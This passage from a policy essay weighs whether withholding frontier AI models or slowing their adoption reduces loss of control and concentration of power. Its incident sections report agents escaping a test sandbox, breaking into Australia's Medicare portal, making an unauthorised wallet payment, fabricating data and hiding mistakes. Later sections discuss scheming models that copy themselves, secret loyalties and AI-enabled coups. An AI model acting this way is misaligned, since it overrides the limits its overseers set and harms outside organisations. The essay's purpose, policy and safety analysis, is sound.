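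The author also thought Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because it posed no significant risk of global catastrophe. That argument is much harder to make for the unreleased models that Mills's sources described in November as difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control.

### Weaker safeguards and few outside witnesses

Apollo Research tests whether AI models can deceive their evaluators. Its paper *AI Behind Closed Doors* says that a model used in-house may have weaker safeguards than a public one. The in-house model may also have permission to change the company's code and run commands on its systems, and staff may give it more sensitive work, especially AI research. If each model helps develop the next, which then replaces it as a researcher, people may find each round of development harder to follow than the last.

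The Apollo researchers worry most about "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to work normally. A scheming model with these permissions could change how its successors are trained and hide copies of itself until people could no longer intervene.

Outsiders have little chance of noticing problems with AI that companies use only internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* reviews more than 20 laws and bills in the United States and the European Union and finds that many use the word "deploy" broadly enough that they could be read to cover internal use, but that reading protects nobody until a regulator enforces it. Researchers also rely mostly on the companies themselves for facts about what happens inside them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents in which AI agents misbehaved, and all 24 came from Anthropic's or OpenAI's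 own publications.

The Apollo report, published in April 2025, acknowledged having little information about how companies used their models internally. The incidents of 2026 have provided some evidence.

### Agents that reached real systems

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts that the models then got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In September OpenAI began publishing reports on other misbehaviour. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* says the first six cases all occurred during training or evaluation and included attempts to hide mistakes and fabricate data. By mid-October there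 were 19 reports. Most of the incidents had happened in May or June, months before OpenAI found or disclosed them.

The best-documented case involves Medicare, which in Australia is the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from government emails:

- 19 June: An internal OpenAI agent, without the usual safeguards of a public model, is researching medical spending. It tries and fails to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It then breaks into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data.
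- 12 August: By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after a review of billions of agent runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 83 days after the breach.
- 11 September: Services Australia's security staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said nobody believed at that stage that it had accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

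Another case shows how little a check before release can catch. On 26 June, the day OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to its first 20 or so outside companies, a model of the same family found a cryptocurrency wallet during a test task and made an unauthorised payment from it. The testers had not given it the wallet. Forlini reports that OpenAI discovered this in September, about two months after releasing GPT-5.6 to the public.

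Outsiders found some incidents first. A group of independent researchers called the Nightingale collective traced agents, apparently OpenAI's, to a German wiki where the agents had been posting messages, and later to several other websites, according to Fortune (2026). No American law requires a developer to report such events. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the worst. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the wiki incident but would not say when, according to Fortune (2026).

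Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four similar cases, in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder behaviour, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website or bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic rated the real-world impact of these milder cases as minimal.

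Testers outside the companies had trouble too. Axios reported that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models during its hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved Anthropic's models, mostly Mythos 5.

These incidents support the claim that AI can cause harm outside a company before anyone releases it. They are weak evidence about takeover, because the agents in the Medicare and wallet cases were trying to finish tasks people had given them, and Anthropic's models had received false information about where they were. They are also weak evidence about release policy, since developers have to train and test every model whether or not they plan to sell it. Withholding a model adds risk mainly by lengthening the time staff use it while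 outsiders can't examine it.

Some of the remedies don't depend on release either. According to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026), OpenAI has blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Such restrictions would probably have prevented the Medicare breach, but they are less reassuring for models like those that reached Hugging Face, which broke out of an isolated environment.

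### How a stall could help

A stall can reduce the damage an AI does when it goes wrong. Suppose a model takes a seriously harmful action once in every million tasks. It would take 100 such actions a day if customers gave it 100 million tasks a day, but only one if they gave it a million. Copies of a model also share its faults, so a situation that confuses one copy may confuse thousands at once. In a hospital where doctors still make the decisions, they can notice the errors and carry on without the software.

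AI is also easier to switch off when people depend on it less. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for all its customers within a few hours, three days after releasing it. The customers lost a useful tool, but hardly any could have rebuilt their operations around it in three days. If hospitals, banks and power companies had relied on the model for ten years, an order to disable it might have led to deaths. Officials would have hesitated to give that order, and so could have lost control of the model.

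This protection has a large gap, because an AI can get into systems whose owners never adopted it. Services Australia, for example, had not adopted the agent that broke into its portal. Pachocki expects agents to become able to enter all but the most secure infrastructure. An organisation that doesn't use AI avoids accidents from its own deployments, but it may lack the best defences against other people's AI.

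### When nobody needs people any more

People could also lose control without any AI rebelling. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. These needs give ordinary people influence, since they can strike, leave or refuse to cooperate. If AI takes over more of the work, institutions can function without most people and have less reason to serve them. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment. Each step may look sensible, and a company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that doesn't.

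In a hypothetical benefits office, 200 officials decide claims, at first by correcting decisions drafted by an AI system. They notice when a new rule treats disabled claimants badly, and some of them object. Ten years later, the system decides every claim, and the office employs ten people who have never decided one. If the system starts making bad decisions, these staff may not recognise them, and they could not take over the work even if they did.

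Slow adoption works against this process by keeping officials, doctors and managers in practice and giving legislators time to decide which decisions people should always make themselves. The process doesn't seem to have gone far in American business, where two thirds of the firms using AI last winter used it only to help people with their tasks.

Withholding release helps much less. Released models can already do a good deal of office work, and companies can keep handing that work to them while developers withhold the strongest models. A developer could also compete directly with human workers by using a withheld model to do the work and selling the results. Neither kind of stall removes the risk permanently, because competition would push people out later if nobody used the delay to change the rules.

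### Faults that show up only in use

A counterargument is that people learn how AI fails by using it widely. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, staff saw failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access. Zvi Mowshowitz praised the pause and the openness about it, but he doesn't accept monitoring as a lasting answer if a model keeps trying to get round its instructions and becomes better at it.

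In that case, internal use was enough to reveal the problem. The number of customers matters less than one might think, because employees alone can run enough tasks to expose a rare fault. Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 tasks. A laboratory test of 10,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of showing it. If 3,000 employees each give the model 100 tasks a day, there is a 95% chance that it appears on the first day. Outside users add variety, however. A fault that appears only with hospital records may never show up among programmers, however many tasks they set.

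Somebody also has to notice the fault, and the evidence can sit in a company's own records for months. Anthropic found three of its four hacking incidents in a first search of about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, which dated from January, only in August, because the first search had missed some of the tests with internet access. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. When a system has outside users and researchers, more people can spot a fault, as the Nightingale collective did, although Services Australia noticed nothing until OpenAI's email.

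A rough calculation with invented numbers shows when release is worth the help it gives to rivals. Suppose each new model has a 5% chance of acquiring a dangerous fault that its developer misses and all later models inherit. Suppose also that release lets outsiders catch half of these faults in time for the developer to fix them, but that it speeds up rivals, which makes the developer hurry and make more mistakes.

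| What the developer does | Chance of a new fault in each model | Share caught by outsiders | Chance that a fault remains at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds four models and withholds them | 5% | None | 18.5% |
| Builds four and releases each one | 5% | Half | 9.6% |
| The same, but in a hurry | 8% | Half | 15.1% |
| The same, but in a great hurry | 12% | Half | 21.9% |
| Builds only two in the same time and withholds them | 5% | None | 9.8% |

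If hurrying raises the chance of a fault from p to q, release lowers the total risk only when outsiders catch more than 1 − p/q of the faults. If the chance rises from 5% to 8%, they must catch more than 37.5%. Outsiders might manage this with ordinary faults such as cheating on tasks. They would do much worse with a model that behaved well whenever it thought someone was watching, so releasing such a model might add the risk from hurrying without much chance of outsiders catching the fault.

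The last row supports the essay's main recommendation. Building half as many models reduces the risk about as much as releasing all of them, even though outsiders see nothing.

### Withheld models and unused models

Withholding release probably does little to prevent loss of control, and may make it more likely if in-house research continues at full speed. Staff use the strongest models for longer before outsiders can examine them, and any faults have more time to spread to successor models. Withholding release helps mainly when the developer also slows training and internal use, or when release would have sped up reckless rivals.

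Slow adoption is more likely to lower the risk of losing control than to raise it. It limits the reach of errors, keeps AI easy to switch off and slows gradual disempowerment, while researchers can still buy the model and study it. They learn less about how it behaves when a hospital or bank builds it into its core operations, but more than a billion people already use AI, so ordinary faults have plenty of chances to show up. Slow adoption does nothing directly about a dangerous model that is still inside the company developing it. Losing enough revenue could slow that company's work, but a developer with patient investors could keep building successors while most of the economy hardly used AI.

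## Would a stall concentrate power?

A developer that keeps its AI under control can still use it to gain power over other people. Withholding the best models makes this easier, because only the developer, and perhaps a government, can use them. But a better model doesn't automatically bring political control. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes several ways a small group could use better models to gain political control, and some of them depend on AI being widely used.

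### A research lead that grows

If a developer's best model speeds up its research and rivals can't use it, the developer may pull further ahead with each new model. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote in September that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. He also wrote that OpenAI had brought some of its plans forward by six months (quoted in Liberty, 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*). Sottiaux was promoting a product, so his post is weak evidence about OpenAI's research as a whole.

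*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much AI would have to increase Anthropic's effective research labour to explain METR's finding that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Progress comes partly from larger training runs, so doubling the overall pace through better algorithms alone would require finding them two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in that search, effective labour has to grow by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. The calculation assumes that AI caused most of the acceleration, so if Tadepalli is right that AI's share is below half, ten is much too high.

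A leader's relative advantage grows only if it improves faster than its rival. If both double their capability every six months, the leader stays ahead by the same factor. But if they start level and a withheld model lets the leader double every three months while the rival still takes six, the leader will be four times as capable as its rival after one year and 16 times as capable after two.

Researchers don't know whether a lead can keep growing like this. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules out the view that a shortage of computing power makes extra research labour nearly useless. But the shortage could still slow research later, and Davidson considers runaway progress "far from inevitable". The leads of 2026 were also short, since OpenAI matched Mythos Preview on one hacking test within three months of the model's announcement.

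The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and public models to widen anyway. To release a model, a company has to build filters, deal with lawyers and teach the model skills such as designing slides, which takes effort away from research. If each release also threatens another group of workers, the company may hold models back to avoid provoking the public or the government. Patel thinks the leading company would earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling today's models. That may be true in the long run, but revenue from customers currently covers nearly all of Anthropic's spending, so it can't neglect them for long.

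### How far ahead are the insiders?

If capability doubles every D months and the internal-public gap is g months, insiders lead by a factor of 2^(g/D).

METR's "time horizon" is the best-known measure of capability with a doubling time. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that it had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The last figure, about 2.92 months, is the closest to the current pace. At that rate, a gap of six months is about 2.05 doublings (6/2.92), or a factor of about 4.1 (2^2.05) in time horizon.

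| Internal-public gap | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 4.1 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 12 months | 17 | 6.9 | 3.6 |

By this measure, the 105 days between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5 gave Anthropic's staff a lead of about 2.3-fold. Doubling the speed of progress would square the factor for any given gap, so a six-month gap would mean a lead of about 17-fold instead of 4.1-fold.

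The factor compares task lengths. If the public's best model succeeds at half of all two-hour tasks, a factor of 4.1 means the insiders' model succeeds at half of all tasks that take about eight hours. It does not mean insiders are four times as productive, let alone as powerful. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and computer security that a program can mark. Most jobs involve more context and more dealing with other people.

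Equal multiples of task length aren't equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR has warned since May that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, confirm that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

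The doubling time looks fairly solid, at least on these tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor cancels out when we compare two models.

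A bigger problem for the formula is that a lead on benchmarks may overstate the lead in practical work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon for real work also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted.

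METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested directly how much a newer model speeds up a researcher. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic released the two models about four months apart. For that gap, the formula gives a factor of 1.9 to 2.6, depending on whether the doubling time is 131 or 89 days. The rough agreement may be luck, because this was a pilot with a single task and the two factors measure different things. An advantage of this size would help a company beat its competitors without putting it beyond anyone's control.

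### Knowing what others don't

A withheld model's discoveries can also give insiders power. Anthropic and OpenAI know of weaknesses in widely used cryptography that most banks can't yet examine. A company could also build a business on a new material or drug target before anyone else knew about it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* warns that a company whose AI rapidly improved itself in-house could gain economic and political power without outsiders noticing, and might eventually rival a state.

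Developers already guard their research knowledge closely. Anthropic said most of its redactions to METR's assessment removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It has a reasonable commercial motive, and perhaps a safety motive, but outsiders still can't see the evidence of how fast its AI is speeding up research.

Secret knowledge usually loses its value when somebody else finds it. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out the encryption method now called RSA. Three researchers in the United States found it independently and published it within about four years, while GCHQ kept its discovery secret until 1997. AI may shorten such monopolies, since two companies found the recent cryptographic weaknesses separately. If the best models are on sale, anyone can use them to look for the same flaws, but a company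 with the only capable model might keep its secrets longer.

### Leaders who need fewer people

Leaders have always needed other people to carry out their plans. Hadshar points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because soldiers and security officers would not attack the parliament building. AI companies depend on their staff too. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Staff don't always use this leverage against the boss, but it limits what a few people at the top can do alone.

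AI workers could remove that limit. Suppose a plot to seize power needs 1,000 people, each with an independent 1% chance of exposing it. Someone will almost certainly expose it. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, the chance of exposure falls to 18%. Stead and Hobbs make a related point about presidents and chief executives, who have to keep generals, officials or board members on their side because these people could remove them. A leader with a loyal AI workforce might no longer need their support.

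In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar identify two further dangers. One is that a few people could gain exclusive access to AI that is very good at hacking, strategy or designing weapons. The other is "secret loyalties", where an AI system appears to work normally but serves a particular person. An army might buy thousands of these systems and discover their loyalty only when somebody used them to stage a coup. Outsiders would find secret loyalties especially hard to detect if only the developer had AI good enough to look for them.

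Withholding release makes exclusive access more likely and secret loyalties harder to find. Slow adoption, by contrast, makes a coup harder, because nobody can use an army's AI to stage one if the army still relies on human soldiers. A plotter would have to win those people over or find a way around them. Hadshar describes a scenario in which a group with overwhelmingly better AI persuades others to hand over power or secretly builds its own military force, but concedes that this is even more like science fiction. Coups also almost never happen in mature democracies.

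AI company leaders still need their staff, especially for high-level planning. Employees have told Mills about their fears, which shows that people inside these companies can alert the public. This protection will weaken if companies replace their staff with AI, which they could do as easily during a stall as at any other time.

### Governments that depend on one supplier

In Hadshar's fictional scenario, a company called Apex AI provides the security systems, data analysis and AI advisers for a US government council that oversees AI. When the president tries to block an Apex merger, the council's economic models predict collapse and the attempt fails. Officials can no longer check the company's advice without using the company's products, even though nobody has seized power by force.

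Governments already have some experience of depending on one supplier. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to enable the Starlink satellite network around Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Ukraine had no comparable alternative, so a private individual in another country effectively decided whether the attack could go ahead. Stead and Hobbs see a warning about AI in the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War over what the military could use Anthropic's models for.

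A government is more likely to end up in this position if one developer withholds its best model from everyone else. Officials then have no independent users to ask about the model's faults and no equally good product to switch to. If models are on general sale, a government can compare suppliers. If it also adopts them slowly, it keeps staff who can do the work without the models.

The American government does have power over its suppliers, though. In June, it got Fable 5 taken offline within hours. Hadshar notes that more government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for government officials to do so. If a withheld model is available only to its developer and one government, the public has to trust both.

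### Who adopts when adoption is slow?

Large companies in rich countries usually benefit first when a technology spreads slowly. Last winter, 18% of American firms used AI, but *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance did. These firms have lawyers to assess liability and programmers to connect AI to their software. Firms that used AI in more parts of the business also tended to perform better, although this may be because successful firms have more money to spend on AI. Developing economies have used past technologies about half as intensively as advanced economies have.

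This is concentration in the ordinary sense. A bank that gains customers because it adopted AI early becomes richer, but it still has competitors, regulators and employees. Its advantage may not last, since a small firm can buy the same model later, probably at a lower price. Slow adoption is more worrying if early adopters use their profits to buy rivals or to lobby for rules that newcomers can't afford to follow.

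### Did approval costs concentrate the seed industry?

Genetically modified crops give some evidence about whether expensive approval rules concentrate an industry in a few firms. The US Department of Agriculture reports that two companies, Bayer and Corteva, supplied the seed for 72% of American maize acres and 66% of soybean acres from 2018 to 2020.

Approval is expensive. In 2007, Nicholas Kalaitzandonakes, Julian Alston and Kent Bradford estimated that a company spent roughly $6 million to $15 million to meet the regulatory requirements for a new maize trait, such as insect resistance. A later survey for the industry group CropLife International put the regulatory cost at $35 million, out of $136 million for developing a trait and bringing it to market. A company that sells its trait on 30 million acres can recover $15 million by charging 50 cents an acre, while one that sells on 300,000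 acres would have to charge $50.

But the maize seed market was already concentrated. In the mid-1990s, when genetically modified maize was just coming on sale, Pioneer sold around 40% of American maize seed. Patents then gave companies strong reasons to merge. A company that owned a useful gene also needed good plant varieties to put it in and the right to use other firms' laboratory methods, and buying the firms that had them could be easier than negotiating licences. Monsanto bought the maize breeder DeKalb in 1998, and DuPont completed its purchase of Pioneer in 1999.

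The vegetable seed industry also consolidated, even though farmers grow hardly any genetically modified vegetables. Monsanto bought the industry's largest company, Seminis, in 2005. The biggest recent mergers, Dow with DuPont in 2017 and Bayer with Monsanto in 2018, joined companies that could already afford approvals.

So patents and mergers probably explain most of the concentration. Approval costs seem to have made it worse by keeping out universities and small firms that might have become competitors. There are only a few exceptions, such as the virus-resistant papaya that public researchers developed for growers in Hawaii. Nobody can say exactly how much the approval rules contributed, because the same companies faced the rules and owned the patents.

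A $35 million approval bill would matter little to a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a leading AI model, but it could bankrupt a start-up that sells software for reading scans. Expensive rules on particular uses are therefore more likely to concentrate the market for AI products than the market for frontier models. Acquisitions are also worth watching, as the seed mergers suggest, because a developer could gain control of an industry by buying the companies that already have the customers, data and approvals.

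### Does power come from inventing AI or from using it?

Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that the countries that gain most from a technological revolution are those that spread the new technology widely through their economies. Many earlier scholars thought the advantage went to whoever dominated the most innovative new industries. Ding tests the two theories on three industrial revolutions.

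In the late nineteenth century, German firms dominated the new chemical industry, especially synthetic dyes, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this largely to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American manufacturers used to make goods ranging from guns to bicycles. American colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who could apply these methods. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips but never overtook the United States, which spread computers more widely through its economy.

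If AI follows this pattern, a country that withholds its best models and hardly uses the others could lose ground to one that widely uses slightly weaker models. A six-month lead in developing models would matter less than having people in factories and hospitals who can use AI. China could gain more from cheap open-weight models used in millions of businesses than the United States would from a secret model used in two companies.

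Ding's theory rests on only three revolutions, each of which took decades and gave other countries time to respond. It is mainly about broad economic strength, whereas a hacking tool can be powerful in the hands of a small team. AI that did the work of engineers might also reduce the need to train many of them. The theory is therefore good evidence against assuming that the inventor wins, but weaker evidence that a secret lead in AI would be harmless.

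### Allies who lose access

A country can also lose access to a model because another government withholds it. The American export order of June 2026 made no exception for allies. It was soon lifted, but it showed them that the US government could cut off their access within hours.

Britain had a similar experience with nuclear weapons. British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, but in 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which stopped the United States from sharing nuclear weapons information with any other country, including allies. Britain responded by building its own bomb, and became another nuclear-armed state when it tested the bomb in 1952. The two countries resumed close cooperation in 1958.

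An ally that lost access to American AI might also try to build its own, but it would need advanced chips, and American companies design most of those. It could instead switch to an open-weight model. They are on average four months behind the best closed models, a gap of about 2.6 times at a doubling time of 89 days. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a cut-off meant to protect American power could push allies towards China, much as customers for new reactors turned to Russian and Chinese suppliers. Some allies have leverage of their own. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips.

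A country that has been slow to adopt AI is hurt less if a supplier cuts it off, because it hardly uses the technology. But if Ding is right, that country also misses the main source of economic strength. An ally therefore has good reason to adopt AI widely while keeping more than one supplier.

### How deployment itself concentrates power

AI companies get much of their power from deployment. Customers may come to depend on a developer's product so heavily that they can't refuse higher prices or new conditions, and governments may come to depend on the taxes it pays. In Hadshar's scenario, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue by 2032, which gives politicians a reason to please them instead of voters. People who rely on AI advisers may also get advice that subtly favours the advisers' developer.

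Wide use also enriches the companies that supply computing power, even when the models are open-weight, because releasing a model doesn't give people the means to run it at scale. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia had 83% of the market for AI chips by value in early 2026, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

A stall in adoption would hold back all of this. Workers would keep the bargaining power that comes from being needed, and AI companies would have less money for chips, acquisitions and lobbying. Hadshar gives another reason a stall might help. If people distrust AI because they think it may not do what they ask, they will deploy less of it, and anyone planning to seize power will also hesitate to rely on it.

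AI companies are still small relative to the world economy. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue was $27 billion in the third quarter, which comes to $108 billion a year, or roughly 0.1% of world GDP. Hadshar notes that no company today earns as much as 1%. Their combined revenue would have to grow about tenfold to reach 1%, which is possible at their recent growth rate but would be hard if customers stopped buying.

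Rivals also find it easier to catch up when models are on sale but little used. They can still copy from the leader's models, while the leader has fewer customers locked into its products and less income to reinvest. Slow adoption thus weakens the economic routes to extreme power.

Withholding release has some of these benefits, because a company can't make the public dependent on a model the public never uses. But the company can keep selling its older models, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, and keep both the income and the secret lead. A partial stall is therefore most likely to concentrate power, because one developer's weaker models are widely used while its best model is available only to its own leaders and a few officials.

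Hadshar acknowledges a possible advantage of having a single developer. Without competitors, it would have less reason to neglect safety, and fewer people could misuse dangerous capabilities. Hadshar doubts that this justifies the danger, partly because rivals would take greater risks to avoid losing when the winner stood to gain so much. They might, for example, put poorly tested AI into their armed forces or use an AI they didn't yet understand to build its successor.

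## How can deployment be slowed without concentrating capability?

Keeping a dangerous model from the public also keeps it from people who could use it to check on companies and governments. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, describes this as a conflict between control and distribution. Control means restricting who can use frontier models or learn how to build them, while distribution means spreading access widely and making companies and governments more open about their own use of AI.

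Barak favours a different mix of restriction and access for each risk. In cybersecurity, Barak expects AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers, so getting it to defenders matters at least as much as blocking attackers. Barak thinks models should refuse dangerous biological questions, but mainly to buy time for other defences. To guard against concentration of power, Barak wants oversight bodies, journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong models too.

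No single measure can reduce the risks of misuse, concentrated power and loss of control all at once. A rule that limits who can use a model makes biological misuse less likely but gives more power to those who keep access, and a rule that widens access does the reverse. Neither rule makes the next model safer to build, which is what matters most for preventing loss of control.

Barak's preference for distribution also depends on the judgement that people can use one model to monitor another, because today's models may cheat at a task but rarely pretend to do it while pursuing an unrelated goal. Barak can't rule out that more capable models will start to scheme. If they also colluded, giving overseers more AI would help much less.

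### Slow the research along with the release

*Beware delaying public deployment* recommends that developers either slow training and internal use whenever they delay a release, or release models that can automate AI research before using those models for that research.

Under the release-first rule, a developer could withhold a model it thought too dangerous to sell, but it would also have to keep the model out of its own research, which would give it a strong reason to make the model safe. The rule would be hard to enforce, because an engineer who tests a model by having it repair training code is also using it for research. It would also give developers an incentive to release models too early, which could increase misuse.

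Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants more than voluntary slowdowns. The September essay proposes turning companies' safety policies into standards that developers must meet to continue development. Auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

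Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the usual objection two days later: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* also quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who said technology companies' lobbying doesn't match their statements. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states.

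Arithmetic shows the extent to which Bessent's objection holds. If a developer leads by L months and slows to a fraction s of its rivals' pace, its lead lasts L/(1 − s) months. A four-month lead at half speed lasts eight months. The developer makes four months' worth of progress in that time, so it gains four extra months for safety work. If it stops completely, its lead lasts four months and it again gains four. The extra time always equals the lead, unless the slowdown also slows rivals who copy from the leader.

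One company or country can't gain much time by slowing down alone. That is a good reason not to rely on voluntary slowdowns, and also a reason for the international coordination that Pachocki wants.

Britain hopes to start such coordination. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office reports that Andy Burnham called on 30 November for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 has an advantage over an agreement among allies because it includes the United States and China. However, its declarations don't bind its members, and the compact's topics are better suited to reporting duties than to a limit on training. Business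 Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law.

### Put duties on internal use

Some laws already regulate what happens inside AI companies. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of their requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The final New York text, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, is closer to California's law than the original version, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

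Both laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party for use. A limited release such as Project Glasswing therefore seems to count, while lending a model to outside testers does not. Internal use isn't deployment either, but it triggers separate duties. The EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models start at a lower threshold, 10^25 operations.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
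|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Due by release | Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and of outside testers' involvement | The same | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and secure the model |
| Due earlier | Publish a safety framework that covers internal use and the security of unreleased models; send the state summaries of internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months | The same, plus a disclosure statement, including major owners, before developing or operating a model in the state | Notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold |
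| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or two for the worst |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

It is less clear how far the EU's rules apply before release. The AI Act exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market, but its preamble says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A developer that never offered a model in Europe could argue that most of the duties didn't apply to it.

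American law places only weak duties on developers' internal use of AI models. Developers write their own frameworks, and the states can fine them for breaking these but can't order them to stop using a model. California's maximum fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The summaries of internal risks are confidential, so legislators and the public may never see them. The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow, mostly requiring death, injury or at least $1 billion of damage, although it includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer. OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal would probably not have been reportable.

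*AI Behind Closed Doors* goes further, recommending that a developer test a model for scheming before staff start using it, limit who can use it and for what, and have a dedicated board oversee internal use. The developer would also send the government a description of the model's capabilities and safeguards before internal use began, and the two would prepare joint emergency plans. Governments already regulate research with dangerous pathogens and new chemicals in similar ways before anyone sells a product.

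Such duties have fairly wide support, at least in principle. OpenAI wrote in September that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems drive research inside the labs. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a conservative Washington think tank, reports that Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. It calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. Paperwork and audits would cost little compared with a training run, but reports can prevent harm only if someone who reads them has the power and the will to act.

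Congress could also override the state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that would do this, while giving AI companies a duty of care and letting the federal government block unsafe models. If Congress blocked releases but dropped the states' rules on internal use, the gap between companies' internal and public models would be more likely to grow.

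### Widen access in stages

A developer could first give a model to people who defend critical software, then to safety researchers, public bodies and allied governments, and finally to everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI already do parts of this. This approach preserves some benefits of public release more than others.

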